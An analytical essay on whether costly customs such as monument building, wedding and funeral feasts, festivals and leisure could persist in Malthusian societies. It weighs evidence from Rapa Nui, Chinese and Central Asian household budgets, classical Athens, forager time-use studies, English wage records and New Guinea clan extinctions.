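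Their main archaeological evidence comes from eastern North America. Elaborate burials first appeared along the northern and western edges of the deciduous forest, where nut-bearing trees were sparse and food supplies presumably varied most. If people built monuments simply because they had surplus food, the first ones should have appeared in the richer forest further south and east. Dunnell adds that archaeologists had assumed maize farming supported the later burial mounds, but found no evidence of it.

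Madsen and colleagues also simulated people who foraged for sugar, raised children and could spend sugar on useless tokens. Wasteful types did better in the long run when the sugar supply was unpredictable and worse when it was constant. Populations evolved to be less wasteful when people could travel further to find food. But the measure of wastefulness included not only spending on tokens but also longer gaps between births and larger stores of sugar. Saving food and having fewer children are useful in a famine, so the simulation doesn't show that the tokens helped.

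A later simulation gave evidence against the hypothesis. In *Agent-based model experiments cast doubt on Dunnell’s adaptive waste explanation*, Carleton, McCauley and colleagues (2019) started with agents that wasted energy about half the time. Selection quickly cut this to between 5% and 7%, however variable the environment was.

The hypothesis also has to explain why people would build mounds instead of having fewer children and storing grain. Madsen and colleagues reply that selection could favour wider birth spacing, and that mound-building would spread too if it caused that spacing. That is possible, but by the definition used here, building is still non-adaptive if there is a way to space births that uses fewer resources.

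It also matters who benefits from the restraint. A family gains if it can turn its own spare time into food during a famine. But if its restraint merely leaves more land or game for everyone, neighbours with more children gain just as much and outnumber it in good years. This shared benefit could favour waste only through selection between groups. Dunnell denies that his idea requires such selection and says the level at which selection works has to be settled case by case.

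Even a private benefit has to be large to offset the waste. If waste reduces a family's descendants by 5% in each of four ordinary generations, the family must leave 23% more descendants than its neighbours in the crisis that follows to match them overall. If the reduction is 1%, it needs to leave only about 4% more.

### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, has long been the standard example of a society ruined by building monuments. *Collapse* (2005), by Jared Diamond, popularised the account that rival chiefs competed to raise ever larger statues and that the islanders felled their palm forest partly to move them. In this account, soil erosion, hunger and war then reduced a population of perhaps 15,000 to a few thousand before the first Europeans arrived in 1722.

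Two studies published in 2024 make that collapse unlikely. Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, where people spread stones to protect their crops. They found less than one square kilometre of gardens, far below earlier estimates, and concluded that the island could have fed only about 3,000 people, close to the number early European visitors reported. J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of fifteen islanders who lived in the last few centuries. A crash in the 1600s should have left signs of a sudden loss of genetic diversity, but the genomes indicated that the population grew steadily, despite the loss of the island's forest, until slave raids and disease devastated it in the 1860s.

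The statues may also have taken less labour than their size suggests. The islanders carved nearly 1,000 over roughly five centuries, or two a year. After an experiment in the 1950s, Thor Heyerdahl's expedition estimated that six men would need about a year to carve a medium-sized one. Carving at that rate would have occupied twelve men, or 1.3% of the men in a population of 3,000. Moving the statues could have been quick. In a later experiment by Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, eighteen people used ropes to rock an upright replica weighing more than four tonnes forward, covering 100 metres in 40 minutes. These figures omit the labour needed to build the stone platforms.

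According to course notes from Portland State University, Hunt and Lipo applied the waste hypothesis to the island, arguing that building statues diverted energy from having children in a harsh and unpredictable place. A stable population fits that idea, but if the statues took 1% or 2% of the islanders' labour, they could hardly have kept the population down. In the earlier model, a 1% levy reduces the population by at most 2%, which would be little protection against a drought that destroyed a third of the crop.

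In 2025 Lipo, Hunt and colleagues published a three-dimensional map of the main statue quarry and identified about thirty separate work areas, which they took as evidence that many small groups carved their own statues without a central ruler. If so, the work was not simply imposed by a chief, and a family group could have stopped carving and used the labour for itself, unless its standing with its neighbours depended on having statues too.

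## Household and public budgets on ritual spending

Spending on a wedding or a funeral was largely up to the family, unlike a king's levy. Household budgets give a fair idea of how much families spent, but it is much harder to tell from them what they got in return.

### The ceremonial fund

In *Peasants* (1966), the anthropologist Eric Wolf divides what a peasant farm produces into four parts. The first is the minimum of calories the family needs. The second, the replacement fund, covers seed, fodder and repairs. The third, the fund of rent, goes to whoever has power over the land. The fourth, the ceremonial fund, is the labour, goods or money that a family puts into weddings and other occasions when it deals with in-laws and neighbours. Wolf thinks every society has a ceremonial fund, because people everywhere have to marry outside the household, keep order and help each other, and they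 always surround these dealings with ceremony.

Some peasant households had very little left for ritual spending. Wolf describes a 40-acre farm in Mecklenburg, in north-eastern Germany, that produced 10,200 pounds of grain a year in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Seed took 3,400 pounds and four horses ate 2,800. The lord took 2,700 of the remaining 4,000 pounds. The last 1,300 gave each member of the family about 1,600 calories a day, too little to live on without a garden and some livestock. The family could not have spared much grain for feasts, but its lord could have.

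In Middle America, by contrast, Wolf reports that a man might have to spend at least a year's local wages to sponsor a community festival, and in some villages between two and twenty times that. Men paid these costs only rarely. A man who sponsors one festival in a working life of thirty years, for one year's wages, gives up about 3% of his lifetime earnings. At twenty years' wages he would give up two-thirds, which nobody living on wages could manage. Rich men, or men whose relatives helped them pay, must therefore have sponsored the most expensive festivals.

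### Chinese families between the wars

John Lossing Buck, an American agricultural economist at the University of Nanking, led the largest historical survey. His team visited 16,786 Chinese farms between 1929 and 1933. Many of the original household records turned up in Nanjing around 2000, and *Chinese Agriculture in the 1930s* (Hu, Zhong and Turvey, 2019) collects the first modern analyses of them. Across about 4,300 households, average spending in Chinese dollars was $69 on weddings, $53 on funerals, $20 on dowries and $10 on birthdays, births of sons and other occasions.

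These sums are averages per household, not shares of a year's income, and they combine families that spent nothing with a few that spent very large amounts, including one that spent $7,000 on funerals. In the same records, families in debt owed $97 on average. They paid around 3% a month, so interest alone would have cost them about $35 a year. A family that borrowed for a wedding could still be paying for it long afterward.

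Writers at the time often blamed weddings and funerals for farmers' debts. Hu and colleagues report no statistical difference in this spending between families that borrowed and families that didn't, so it can't explain who fell into debt. But smaller farms spent proportionately more on weddings and funerals than larger ones, and families that needed cash for them were willing to borrow at almost any interest rate. The chapter on credit attributes this to the pressure to save face.

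In *Inputs, Outputs and Living Standards in Rural China*, Wang, Guo and Deng (2023) use Buck's survey to argue that rural people ate quite well despite civil war and a weak government. If they are right, the typical farmer paid for weddings out of a surplus, and the spending is harder to explain among the poorest families.

The amount that poor urban families spent on food limited what they could spend on ritual. The Sussex Global Income Inequality Project's *GII Survey Report* summarises a 1924 study of 1,000 Peking rickshaw pullers, who spent 80% of their budgets on food. The other 20% had to cover rent, fuel and clothing, so there can't have been much left for ritual in an ordinary year. A wedding or funeral would have meant borrowing, and these men were already turning to friends and pawnbrokers to cover everyday expenses.

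Some ritual spending is recorded under other headings. The social researcher Sidney Gamble and two Chinese colleagues persuaded 283 Peking families to keep accounts for a year. According to *Chinese Budgets*, a newspaper report from 1934, the average family spent about £42. Gamble's team counted feasts and presents as recreation, along with wine, tobacco and theatre tickets, and all but three families recorded some spending in that category. Northern Chinese ate rice mainly at New Year and other celebrations, so some festival spending was probably counted as food. One family spent £62 on clothes in the year that one son married and another became engaged.

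### Festivals and war in Athens

Public budgets are easier to compare with the labour estimates for pyramids and cathedrals. In *Public Spending and Democracy in Classical Athens* (2015), the historian David Pritchard found that Athens spent far more on war than on festivals. Festivals cost about 100 talents a year, including what rich citizens paid towards them. War cost about 500 talents a year in the 370s BC and about 1,500 in the 420s. These figures contradict the ancient writer Plutarch, who complained that the Athenians had spent more on staging plays than on fighting for their freedom.

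A talent was 6,000 drachmas, and a skilled worker in the late fifth century earned about a drachma a day. The money spent on the festivals would therefore have paid for 600,000 working days, or 2,000 men working 300 days a year. If Athens and its countryside had 250,000 people, and 30% were men of working age, that was 2.7% of male labour. Church building in northern France probably took a similar share at its height.

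Comparing ritual spending with military spending suggests how much pressure rival states could have put on a city to cut its rituals. If the Athenians had abolished every festival in the 420s and spent the money on the fleet, their military spending would have risen by only 7%. In the 370s it would have risen by 20%, which might have mattered more. Even then, the city would have lost whatever it gained from the festivals. Some of the money bought cattle for sacrifice, and citizens ate most of the meat.

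Athens was also unusual for a Malthusian society, because it imported grain and in the 420s collected tribute from an empire. Its festivals are good evidence of what a rich city could sustain, but they don't show what poor farmers would pay for.

### Very poor households today

Modern surveys measure ritual spending far more carefully than historical ones, but they cover people living in very different conditions. In *The Economic Lives of the Poor* (2007), the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo used household surveys from thirteen countries to study people living on roughly a dollar a day or less, adjusted for price differences. In Udaipur, a district of north-western India, more than 99% of these households had spent money on a wedding, funeral or religious festival in the past year. The median household spent 10% of its annual budget on festivals, although only 57% of the households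 said they had enough to eat all year round. In Panama, Guatemala and Nicaragua, by contrast, most poor families spent little of their money on festivals.

Funerals are rarer and cost more. Anne Case and colleagues, in *Paying the Piper* (2013), studied 3,751 deaths in a poor part of South Africa between 2003 and 2005. An adult's funeral cost on average as much as a year's income, measured as the median income per person among black South Africans. For a household of six with that income per person, this would equal about two months of the household's total income. About a quarter of the dead had some kind of funeral insurance, and about a quarter of households borrowed to pay.

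The newest evidence covers whole populations, not just the very poor. Aldashev and Danzer's *Regulating Ceremonial Spending* (2026) uses surveys that asked several thousand households in Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan about weddings, funerals, births and anniversaries.

| | Tajikistan, 2007–11 | Kyrgyzstan, 2010–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average ceremonial spending | $336 | $251 |
| Average household income | $2,889 | $4,148 |
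| Spending ÷ income | 12% | 6% |
| Households holding a wedding in a year | 7% | 4% |

These averages reflect a few very large expenses. A Tajik wedding could easily cost more than a year's household income, but only one family in fourteen held one in any given year.

Poor families spend nearly as much on ceremonies as rich ones. Aldashev and Danzer estimate that a 1% rise in household income goes with only a 0.1% to 0.24% rise in ceremonial spending. A family with half the average income would therefore spend 85% to 93% as much as an average family. If the average family spends 12% of its income on ceremonies, the poorer one spends 20% to 22%. This is the opposite of the prediction from the threshold models, in which people buy luxuries only after meeting more basic needs.

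None of these families, however poor, lives in a Malthusian society. Tajikistan had about 31 births and only 5 or 6 deaths per 1,000 people a year in this period, whereas both rates were 35 in the earlier model of a Malthusian society. Vaccines, antibiotics, food aid and money from relatives abroad keep alive many children who would once have died, and contraception lets parents spend extra income on things other than more children. A family that spends a fifth of its income on ceremonies can still raise four children. The surveys are good evidence that people will go short to pay for a ceremony, but they can't show whether such people would have had fewer surviving children than thriftier neighbours in 1300.

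### What guests give back

A budget normally records what a host spends on a feast, without subtracting what the family later eats at other people's feasts. The difference can be large when the host feeds the neighbours. There is no such return when people destroy what they offer, as when they burn incense and paper money, or when the Xhosa of southern Africa killed their cattle in the 1850s because of a prophecy.

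Suppose ten families each earn 100 a year, and each spends 10 of it on a feast for all ten. Fireworks and burnt offerings use up 2, and the families share the remaining 8 equally as food. Each family eats 0.8 at its own feast and 7.2 at the other nine. A survey would record ritual spending as 10% of income, although each family loses only 2%.

That is too generous, because a banquet costs more than the ordinary meals it replaces. People eat meat instead of millet, and they eat more than they need. If festive food saves a family only half its price in ordinary food, the 8 the family eats is worth 4, and the net cost is 6%. In the table, these net costs work like the levy in the earlier model. The last column gives the growth of a family that stops giving feasts and is no longer invited to anyone else's.

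| What the guests return | Net cost, share of income | Long-run fall in population | Growth of a family that withdraws, per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 19% | 2.8 |
| Food worth half its price | 6% | 12% | 1.6 |
| Food worth its full price | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, the family that withdraws would need about 1,400 years to double, and longer with the weaker responses to income that economists estimate for England. A custom that looks ruinous in a household budget could therefore survive for most of recorded history, provided that hosts could count on being invited as guests in return.

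A family that stopped giving feasts but kept getting invitations would do much better, since it would save 10 and still eat 7.2. Its neighbours have a strong reason to prevent this, most obviously by no longer inviting the family.

Chen, an economist who studied ceremonies in rural China, reports that guests' gifts mainly go towards paying for the event, so adding hosts' spending to guests' gifts counts much of the same money twice. VoxChina's *In Rural China, Gift-Giving Is an Increasingly Costly Competition* puts gifts at 10% of income and rising. Most of that money circulates among households in the village, and the real loss to the village is what hosts then burn or waste.

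A gift can harm a family when it is given, even if the family gets it back within five years. *Costly Posturing* (2017), also based on surveys in rural China, describes poor families that cut back on food to buy presents for neighbours' weddings and funerals. If a woman in such a family is pregnant, her child's health may suffer permanently. Selection could act on this kind of damage, which an average net cost of 2% would not show.

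### Insurance, credit and status

Ritual spending may also give families a form of insurance that doesn't appear in their budgets. A funeral can cost more than a household can pay from one year's harvest. If every guest brings a little money, the village spreads the cost over many households and many years.

A feast can also help its host raise a loan. Tsai's *Banquet Banking* quotes Gamble's account of a Chinese savings society whose thirty members met at the house of a Mr Chang, who needed money. Chang paid for the feast at that meeting, and the members shared the expense of feasts at later ones. In societies of this kind, each member typically pays in a fixed sum at every meeting and a different member takes the whole pot. If thirty people had brought $3 each, Chang would have collected $90, close to the average debt of an indebted farmer in Buck's survey. At 3% a month, a moneylender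 would have charged about $32 in interest on that sum over a year. Organisers of such societies often paid no interest, so hosting a feast could cost less than borrowing from a moneylender.

The insurance explanation does not always fit, however. Chen (2011) compared it with status seeking and the influence of neighbours, using gift records for every household in three poor Chinese villages. Risk pooling was not a significant reason for giving, but the influence of neighbours was. When neighbours gave 1% more per occasion, a family increased its own gifts by 0.13% to 0.34%. If everybody responds in this way, an initial 10% rise in gifts grows to between 11% and 15%.

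One family's gain in status is another's loss, as with the luxuries that Wu thinks attract mates. The village would be better off if everyone spent less on rituals, but a family that cuts back alone looks stingy or poor.

Two attempts to break this deadlock give some idea of how much of the spending people would gladly give up. In 2008 Tajikistan limited weddings to 150 guests and four cars, with police counting guests and fines of around $580. In Kyrgyzstan, where parliament rejected a national limit, two southern districts adopted local ones in 2011 and 2012. Villagers there enforced the limits mostly by staying away from later celebrations held by families that had overspent. Aldashev and Danzer find that both approaches reduced spending. The Tajik law worked mainly where police were active, and the Kyrgyz agreements mainly among people who trusted others. Households saved more in Kyrgyzstan.

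Villagers enforced limits on lavish weddings, which would be odd if such weddings had been indispensable for insurance or cooperation. Much of the spending was probably a contest between families, who preferred to end the contest together. They kept holding weddings, but a smaller feast can still introduce the in-laws and oblige the guests to return the invitation. At least part of the original expense was therefore non-adaptive, even if the custom of feasting was adaptive.

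### Costly rules in American communes

Another theory holds that the expense itself is useful. In a group that shares work and food, everyone gains from cooperation, but each member is tempted to let the others do the work. Demanding rules can keep out people who only want the benefits, because someone with no real commitment won't put up with years of fasting or odd clothes. Those who stay can trust each other more. A less demanding ritual would not keep freeloaders out, since they would put up with it too.

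In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested whether costly requirements helped communes last, using historical records of 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. They counted how many such requirements each commune imposed, such as giving up alcohol or meat, surrendering possessions or limiting contact with outsiders. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many as secular ones. Those with more requirements lasted longer among religious communes, but not among secular ones. In an earlier analysis of 200 communes, Sosis found that 39% of the religious ones were still going after twenty years, compared with 6% of the secular ones.

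The secular result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. If hardship alone kept out freeloaders, a socialist commune that banned meat should have benefited as much as a Christian one. Sosis and Bressler think that rules work better when members regard them as sacred, because people stop weighing each rule against its practical benefits. That is plausible, but it means the rules alone don't explain the whole benefit. Strong believers might accept more rules and also work harder for each other, in which case the rules would be a sign of commitment without doing much to produce it. Communes that lasted also had more time to add rules and leave records of them.

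Unlike feasts, many of these rules may have improved a commune's budget, because a commune that gives up tobacco, alcohol and jewellery has more left for food and tools. Members still found such rules hard to keep, which is enough for the theory. The study is therefore better evidence about fasting and plain dress than about fireworks or funeral banquets.

A commune can also last without its members leaving many descendants. The celibate Shakers lasted more than two centuries. The Hutterites, one of Hanson's examples of groups with high birth rates, also live under strict rules, such as holding property in common and dressing plainly, but they traditionally had many children. About 400 of them settled in colonies in North America in the 1870s, and their descendants now number around 50,000, a doubling roughly every 21 years. They had plenty of prairie to farm and, later, modern medicine,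 so we don't know how well the same way of life would have competed where the land was already full.

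## Time-use and wage evidence on leisure

Leisure is less visible than pyramids or weddings, but it takes time people could have spent growing food or earning wages. If leisure is a luxury, the dream-time argument implies that people near subsistence should have had little of it, apart from what Hanson regards as vestiges of forager life. He also thinks farmers worked longer hours than foragers. Anthropologists have recorded how people in small societies spend their days, and economic historians have estimated how many days a year English labourers worked.

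### How hard foragers work

The best-known claim for abundant leisure comes from the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's *The Original Affluent Society*. He estimated that hunter-gatherers spent three to five hours a day on food production, and argued that they worked no longer than that because they wanted little.

Much of his evidence came from the Ju/'hoansi (also called the !Kung), who lived by hunting and gathering in the Kalahari Desert. In *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi*, Richard Lee (2013) describes how, for four weeks in July 1964, he checked at sunrise and sunset what everyone in one camp was doing. Adults spent 2.4 days a week, or about 20 hours, getting food, which gave each person in the camp 2,355 calories a day. Pat Draper found an average of 2.3 days a week at seven other camps in 1969.

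Hunting and gathering are only part of the work. Lee later added about 6 hours a week for making and repairing tools and 19 for housework, which includes cracking nuts, butchering meat and fetching water. The total came to 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women, still without childcare. Lee reports in *Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in an egalitarian society* that mothers and other women did over 90% of the care of young children, so the total understates women's work more than men's. But women often gathered while carrying a child, so we can't simply add childcare hours to the total.

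*The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (Kaplan, 2000) collects the main criticisms. Lee's diary covered four weeks just before the leanest months of the year. Sahlins's other main source, a 1948 survey in northern Australia, was weaker still. The group with the best data consisted of nine adults from a mission station whom researchers had persuaded to live off the land. The group had no children to feed, and by the fifth day several of the men wanted to walk into town for flour and rice.

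Kaplan also questions whether the Ju/'hoansi were well fed. The demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with them, saw much leisure even in the worst season, but also very thin people who complained of hunger all year. Lee and Howell weighed 201 people and found that adults lost only 0.7% to 2.3% of their weight between October and January, compared with seasonal losses of 6% or more in some other African societies. These small losses are evidence against severe seasonal hunger, though people who are always underfed can also have a stable weight. If people were hungry and had time to spare, we need to explain why they didn't look for more food.

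### Farming and markets

Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021) compared the time and energy that societies spend on getting food. They measured oxygen use during everyday tasks among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, and the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia. They also collected published figures for 14 foraging societies and 22 that practise horticulture, or small-scale farming without ploughs. Foragers averaged 4.5 hours a day and horticulturalists 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Times varied much more within each group, from 2.6 to 7.0 hours among foragers and from 1.8 to 8.5 among horticulturalists.

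Farming produced more food in about the same time. Horticulturalists got around 2,160 calories per hour of work and foragers around 730. Many of the horticulturalists had metal tools, so early farmers probably got less.

*Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) uses a broader definition of work that includes housework and childcare. Its data come from eight small societies, where anthropologists visited randomly chosen people at random times of day between 1972 and 1987 and made 45,019 observations of 863 adults. Men who did no work for the market worked about 45 to 47 hours a week, and men who worked only for the market worked about 10 to 15 hours more. Women worked about 53 hours a week in either case.

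| People | Activities counted as work | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ju/'hoansi, 1964 | Hunting and gathering | 17–20 |
| Ju/'hoansi, 1964 | The same, plus tools and housework | 42 |
| 14 foraging societies | Getting food, and some processing | 32 |
| 22 horticultural societies | Getting food, and some processing | 29 |
| Hadza | Getting, processing and eating food, tools, water, firewood | Men 50, women 40 |
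| Eight small societies, no market work | All of these except eating, plus housework and childcare | Men 45–47, women 53 |

The differences in the table come at least as much from definitions as from ways of life. Comparing people within one population avoids much of this problem. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues did this in the Philippines for *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta hunter-gatherers* (2019). Four times a day, they recorded what 142 Agta adults in ten camps were doing. The adults spent an average of 35% of daylight hours at leisure, or a little over four hours a day.

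Among the Agta, the share of outside work that was not foraging, most of it farm labour, ranged from none in some camps to 80% in others. People in a camp at 80% spent about 13 percentage points more of their daylight on outside work than people in a camp at zero. With twelve hours of daylight, that is 11 hours a week, close to the ten given in the University of Cambridge's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019). Women lost most of the leisure. But the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only ten camps, and the Agta mostly worked in other people's rice fields. They also traded meat for rice with about 2.5 times as many calories, which made foraging more rewarding than it would have been before there were farmers to trade with.

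The evidence only partly supports Hanson's claim that farmers worked longer than foragers. Taking up farm labour seems to have reduced Agta women's leisure, but horticulturalists in general don't work longer than foragers. None of these studies provides much evidence about peasants with ploughs and landlords, who made up most of the population in the societies that built cathedrals.

### The English working year

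Historical English accounts often record what a labourer earned per day, but seldom how many days he worked. Historians have usually assumed 250 days a year. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf 2018) instead collects 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year and compares them with day wages. If men could choose between the two kinds of job, both should have paid about the same over a year. Suppose a yearly contract was worth 600 pence, including food and lodging. A day labourer earning 4 pence a day would have had to work 150 days to earn as much.

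The table shows their results alongside more direct estimates.

| Period | Days of paid work a year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1348 | About 200 | Yearly against daily pay |
| After the Black Death | 100–150 | Yearly against daily pay |
| 1361–62 | 105–126 | A full year's salary paid for 21 weeks' work |
| Medieval, some workers | 165 | Estimate by Ian Blanchard |
| Industrial Revolution | Over 300 | Yearly against daily pay |
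| Industrial Revolution | Up to 330 | Estimate by Hans-Joachim Voth |

The medieval figures depend heavily on the assumed value of food and lodging. Before the plague, cash made up less than 20% of a yearly worker's pay, and Humphries and Weisdorf valued the rest using Allen's respectability basket. If employers provided a quarter less than that, the estimated working year would be about a fifth shorter. If yearly workers accepted lower pay in return for a steady job, however, day labourers worked more days than the comparison suggests. Humphries and Weisdorf calculate that adjusting for this could raise the figure just after the plague to 130 or 140 days.

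After the plague, the law also pushed people into yearlong contracts, and yearly pay was slow to rise. Part of the apparent fall in working days may therefore reflect how employers held down yearly pay. Many labourers had their own land to farm, so a day without wages was not necessarily a day off.

Voth used court records to get more direct evidence of how people spent their time. Witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing when a crime took place, so their testimony is somewhat like the anthropologists' random visits. Bhui and colleagues cite his finding that men in London worked about 2,300 hours a year in the mid-eighteenth century and 3,300 by the early nineteenth. At eleven hours a day, this is a rise from about 209 days to 300. Witnesses were not a random sample of Londoners, but it is hard to see why that alone would produce such a large increase.

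Allen and Weisdorf calculated how many days a labourer needed to work to afford a fixed basket of goods, and compared this with estimates of the days people actually worked. They concluded that rural labourers twice lengthened their working year because of hardship, while town labourers increasingly worked more than they needed to, perhaps to buy goods such as tea and sugar. The rural evidence fits badly with the idea that custom fixed the amount of leisure, since people gave up leisure when they had to.

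### Holy days

The medieval church told people to rest on Sundays and on perhaps 40 to 50 feast days a year. Taking out 52 Sundays and 45 feast days leaves 268 days for work. If a labourer did only 150 days of paid work, feast days account for about a fifth of the other 215 days, so they explain only a small part of the short medieval working year.

A family that ignored the feasts and found paid work on all forty-five days could still have earned up to 17% more. On the stronger of the English estimates of how income affected population growth, it would have grown about 1.3 per 1,000 a year faster than its neighbours, enough to double relative to them in roughly 500 years. But church courts could punish people for working on feast days, and few employers would have been hiring, so holy days, like a levy, were hard for one family to escape.

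Rulers could abolish holy days, however. In 1536 Henry VIII's government removed most of the feasts that fell during harvest, complaining that they encouraged idleness and left crops to spoil. A day's rest reduced output most in that season. A holy day in January, when there was little to do in the fields, may have hardly reduced it at all.

### Too little food to work

The economist Robert Fogel argued in his 1993 Nobel lecture that many of the poor worked little because they didn't eat enough. A body uses most of its food to stay alive, and only what is left can fuel work. A man who ate 2,100 calories a day and needed 1,800 to live with almost no activity would have 300 left for work. If heavy labour burned an extra 300 calories an hour, he could sustain only one hour of it a day without losing weight.

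Fogel estimated how much food was available in France and England around 1790, and how unequally people shared it. He concluded that in France the poorest tenth of the labour force lacked the energy for regular work, and the next tenth could manage less than three hours of light work a day. In England, he concluded, the poorest 3% could not work at all, and the rest of the bottom fifth could do about six hours of light work or one hour of heavy work. These results depend on his estimate of the average food supply, which historians still dispute, and on his assumption about how much of it the poor received.

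Even if lack of food limited how much the poorest could work, it can't explain the short working year after the Black Death. Labourers then earned much more than their grandparents had, yet apparently worked fewer days. Lack of food also can't fully explain why hungry people don't work more to get more food, since that depends on how much another hour of work would earn.

### When another hour pays

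Most work returns far more energy than it uses. According to Kraft and colleagues, Hadza men burned about 709 calories a day getting food, not counting what they would have burned at rest. Over about seven hours, that is roughly 100 calories an hour, while the average return among foragers is 730 calories an hour. But the last hour of the day may return much less than the average hour.

In Lee's figures, vegetable foods other than mongongo nuts, the Ju/'hoansi's staple, supplied about one calorie per gram. If a woman digging for roots on ground her camp had already picked over found 150 grams in an hour and burned 250 calories, she would have been better off resting. An English labourer in 1650 gained far more food energy from an hour's work. Clark's poorest labourers earned the equivalent of nine pounds of wheat a day, or about 10,800 calories, which comes to 1,080 an hour over a ten-hour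 day.

| Calories for one extra hour | Digging for scarce roots | Paid labour, England, 1650 |
|---|---|---|
| Food obtained or earned | 150 | 1,080 |
| Extra energy burned | 250 | 300 |
| Net gain | −100 | +780 |

The labourer gains about a third of an adult's daily food if somebody hires him. A man with no food could therefore soon have earned enough to eat if he had a job waiting. This suggests that Fogel's limit mattered most for people who could not get hired, perhaps because they were already too weak, or who had to spend most of their wages on their children.

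Sharing can also make extra work unrewarding for the person who does it. Lee calculates that a day of hunting brought in about 7,230 calories on average and a day of gathering 12,000. If a camp of 31 people shared the food equally, a hunter's family of four would get about 930 calories from his extra day. At the Hadza rate, he would burn about 800 over eight hours, so his family would gain only about 130, though the camp as a whole would gain much more. As long as everybody shared, a family that preferred leisure therefore had only slightly fewer descendants than its harder-working neighbours.

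In some seasons, extra effort would have achieved nothing. After high winds destroyed most of one area's nut crop in 1974, Ju/'hoansi told the anthropologist Polly Wiessner that there was nothing worth hunting or gathering, and they spent their time chatting and mending tools. Kaplan also describes the G/wi, another Kalahari people, who rested in the shade from about ten in the morning until four to avoid heatstroke. He adds that foragers who worked harder might have exhausted their food supply.

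Farmers had slack seasons too, which is one reason monuments could use fewer resources than their total labour suggests. English day wages rose during the hay and corn harvests, when everybody needed workers at once. If the harvest limited how much land a family could farm, even a hard-working family would have had spare time in winter.

### Chosen leisure and enforced rest

Leisure is a costly value only if people could have used the time to support more children. We can't tell whether they could from total hours alone. Ideally, we would know how people responded when offered paid work at the usual wage in a slack season. Those who took it had been idle for lack of work, while those who were fit and well fed but refused it were choosing leisure. If people worked more once given extra food, hunger had been limiting how much they worked.

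England after the Black Death comes closest to such a test. Employers were short of workers and labourers could afford to eat well, so unemployment and hunger don't explain a short working year well. The historian Christopher Dyer thinks medieval workers aimed for a certain amount of cash or goods and stopped once they had it. If Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates are even roughly right, many people were choosing free time over income.

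Choosing leisure over extra work could have reduced a family's descendants as much as giving a tenth of its children to a monastery. A family that worked 250 days instead of 150 would have earned two-thirds more. With the stronger English estimate, it would have grown by about 4.4 per 1,000 a year relative to its neighbours, which implies a selection coefficient of about 0.1 against the more leisured families. That coefficient is probably too high, because the extra work would have required more food and taken time from the family's own land. Even at that strength, selection over the six generations between 1350 and 1500 would only have halved the odds of a preference for leisure. These labourers were also unusually well paid, so their behaviour fits Hanson's view that wealth lets people indulge themselves.

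Before the plague, when wages were low, English labourers apparently did about 200 days of paid work a year. This would be a better counterexample if they had turned down more work, but England had too many workers for its land, so they may not have been offered any. Humphries and Weisdorf leave open whether the later increase in working days was voluntary. People may have worked more to buy new goods, or because they had more children to feed and less land to fall back on.

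The most direct evidence would be counts of surviving children, and some exist for the Agta. Dyble and colleagues note that the more settled, agricultural camps had worse health and higher child mortality, but also higher fertility. Abigail Page and colleagues (2016) had earlier found in the same population that the extra births outweighed the deaths, so women in these camps raised more surviving children. We would expect this if leisure were non-adaptive. But women who settled down also moved camp less often and ate a different diet, either of which could have shortened the time between births, so the loss of leisure may have contributed little to the increase.

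## Cases in which competition removed costly practices, and how fast

The practices historians can study are a biased sample, because a custom that ruined its holders within a few generations might have left no accounts or buildings. Monasteries, cathedrals, wedding feasts and holy days all lasted long enough for somebody to record them. Suppose that, for each of three customs, half of a population starts with it, and that the customs reduce their holders' descendants by 1%, 5% and 10% per generation. After 1,000 years, or forty generations, 40% of people still have the 1% custom and 11% the 5% custom, but only 1.5% have the 10% custom. A historian studying the population at that point will mostly find customs that did little harm, and may wrongly conclude that competition was always weak.

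Records of how practices ended have a different bias, toward sudden political causes. Chroniclers write down an emperor's decree or a lost war, but nobody notices that devout families have had slightly fewer grandchildren for three centuries. The endings we know about will therefore tend to be sudden and political, even if most costly practices declined gradually. Measured rates are useful because they depend less on what people found memorable.

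### Clans in New Guinea

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) made the best-known attempt to measure selection between groups. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection*, they used anthropologists' accounts of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often clans ceased to exist. According to Peter Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, 18% of clans among the Mae Enga, a highland people, disappeared per 25-year generation. Across several peoples the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, cite the same study for a rate of 10%, so the typical figure depends on how one summarises the data.

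Soltis and colleagues inferred that a single practice that helped groups survive would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A rough calculation gives similar times. Suppose only clans without the practice die out, at the rate in the left-hand column, and surviving clans split to fill the empty land. The odds of the practice (the ratio of clans with it to clans without it) then grow like those of an advantageous gene.

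| Clans without the practice lost per generation | Years for it to spread from 10% to 90% of clans |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6,800 |
| 10% | 1,040 |
| 16.7% | 600 |
| 31.3% | 290 |

The same times apply to a harmful practice falling from 90% of clans to 10%. They hold only if this one practice decides which clans survive, but clans also lost wars because they were small, unlucky or short of allies. If 18% of clans with a harmful cult disappeared per generation, compared with 15% of clans without it, the cult would take about 3,000 years to fall from 90% to 10%. So 500 to 1,000 years is about the fastest we could expect for most practices, unless people also copied their neighbours.

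Copying could be much faster, since a clan can adopt a neighbour's alliance custom or drop a lavish feast without anybody dying. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a 2020 review, distinguishes conquest and faster population growth from copying successful groups and moving to live with them. Only conquest and faster growth resemble natural selection on groups. Copying and migration depend on people's decisions and need not change how many descendants anyone leaves.

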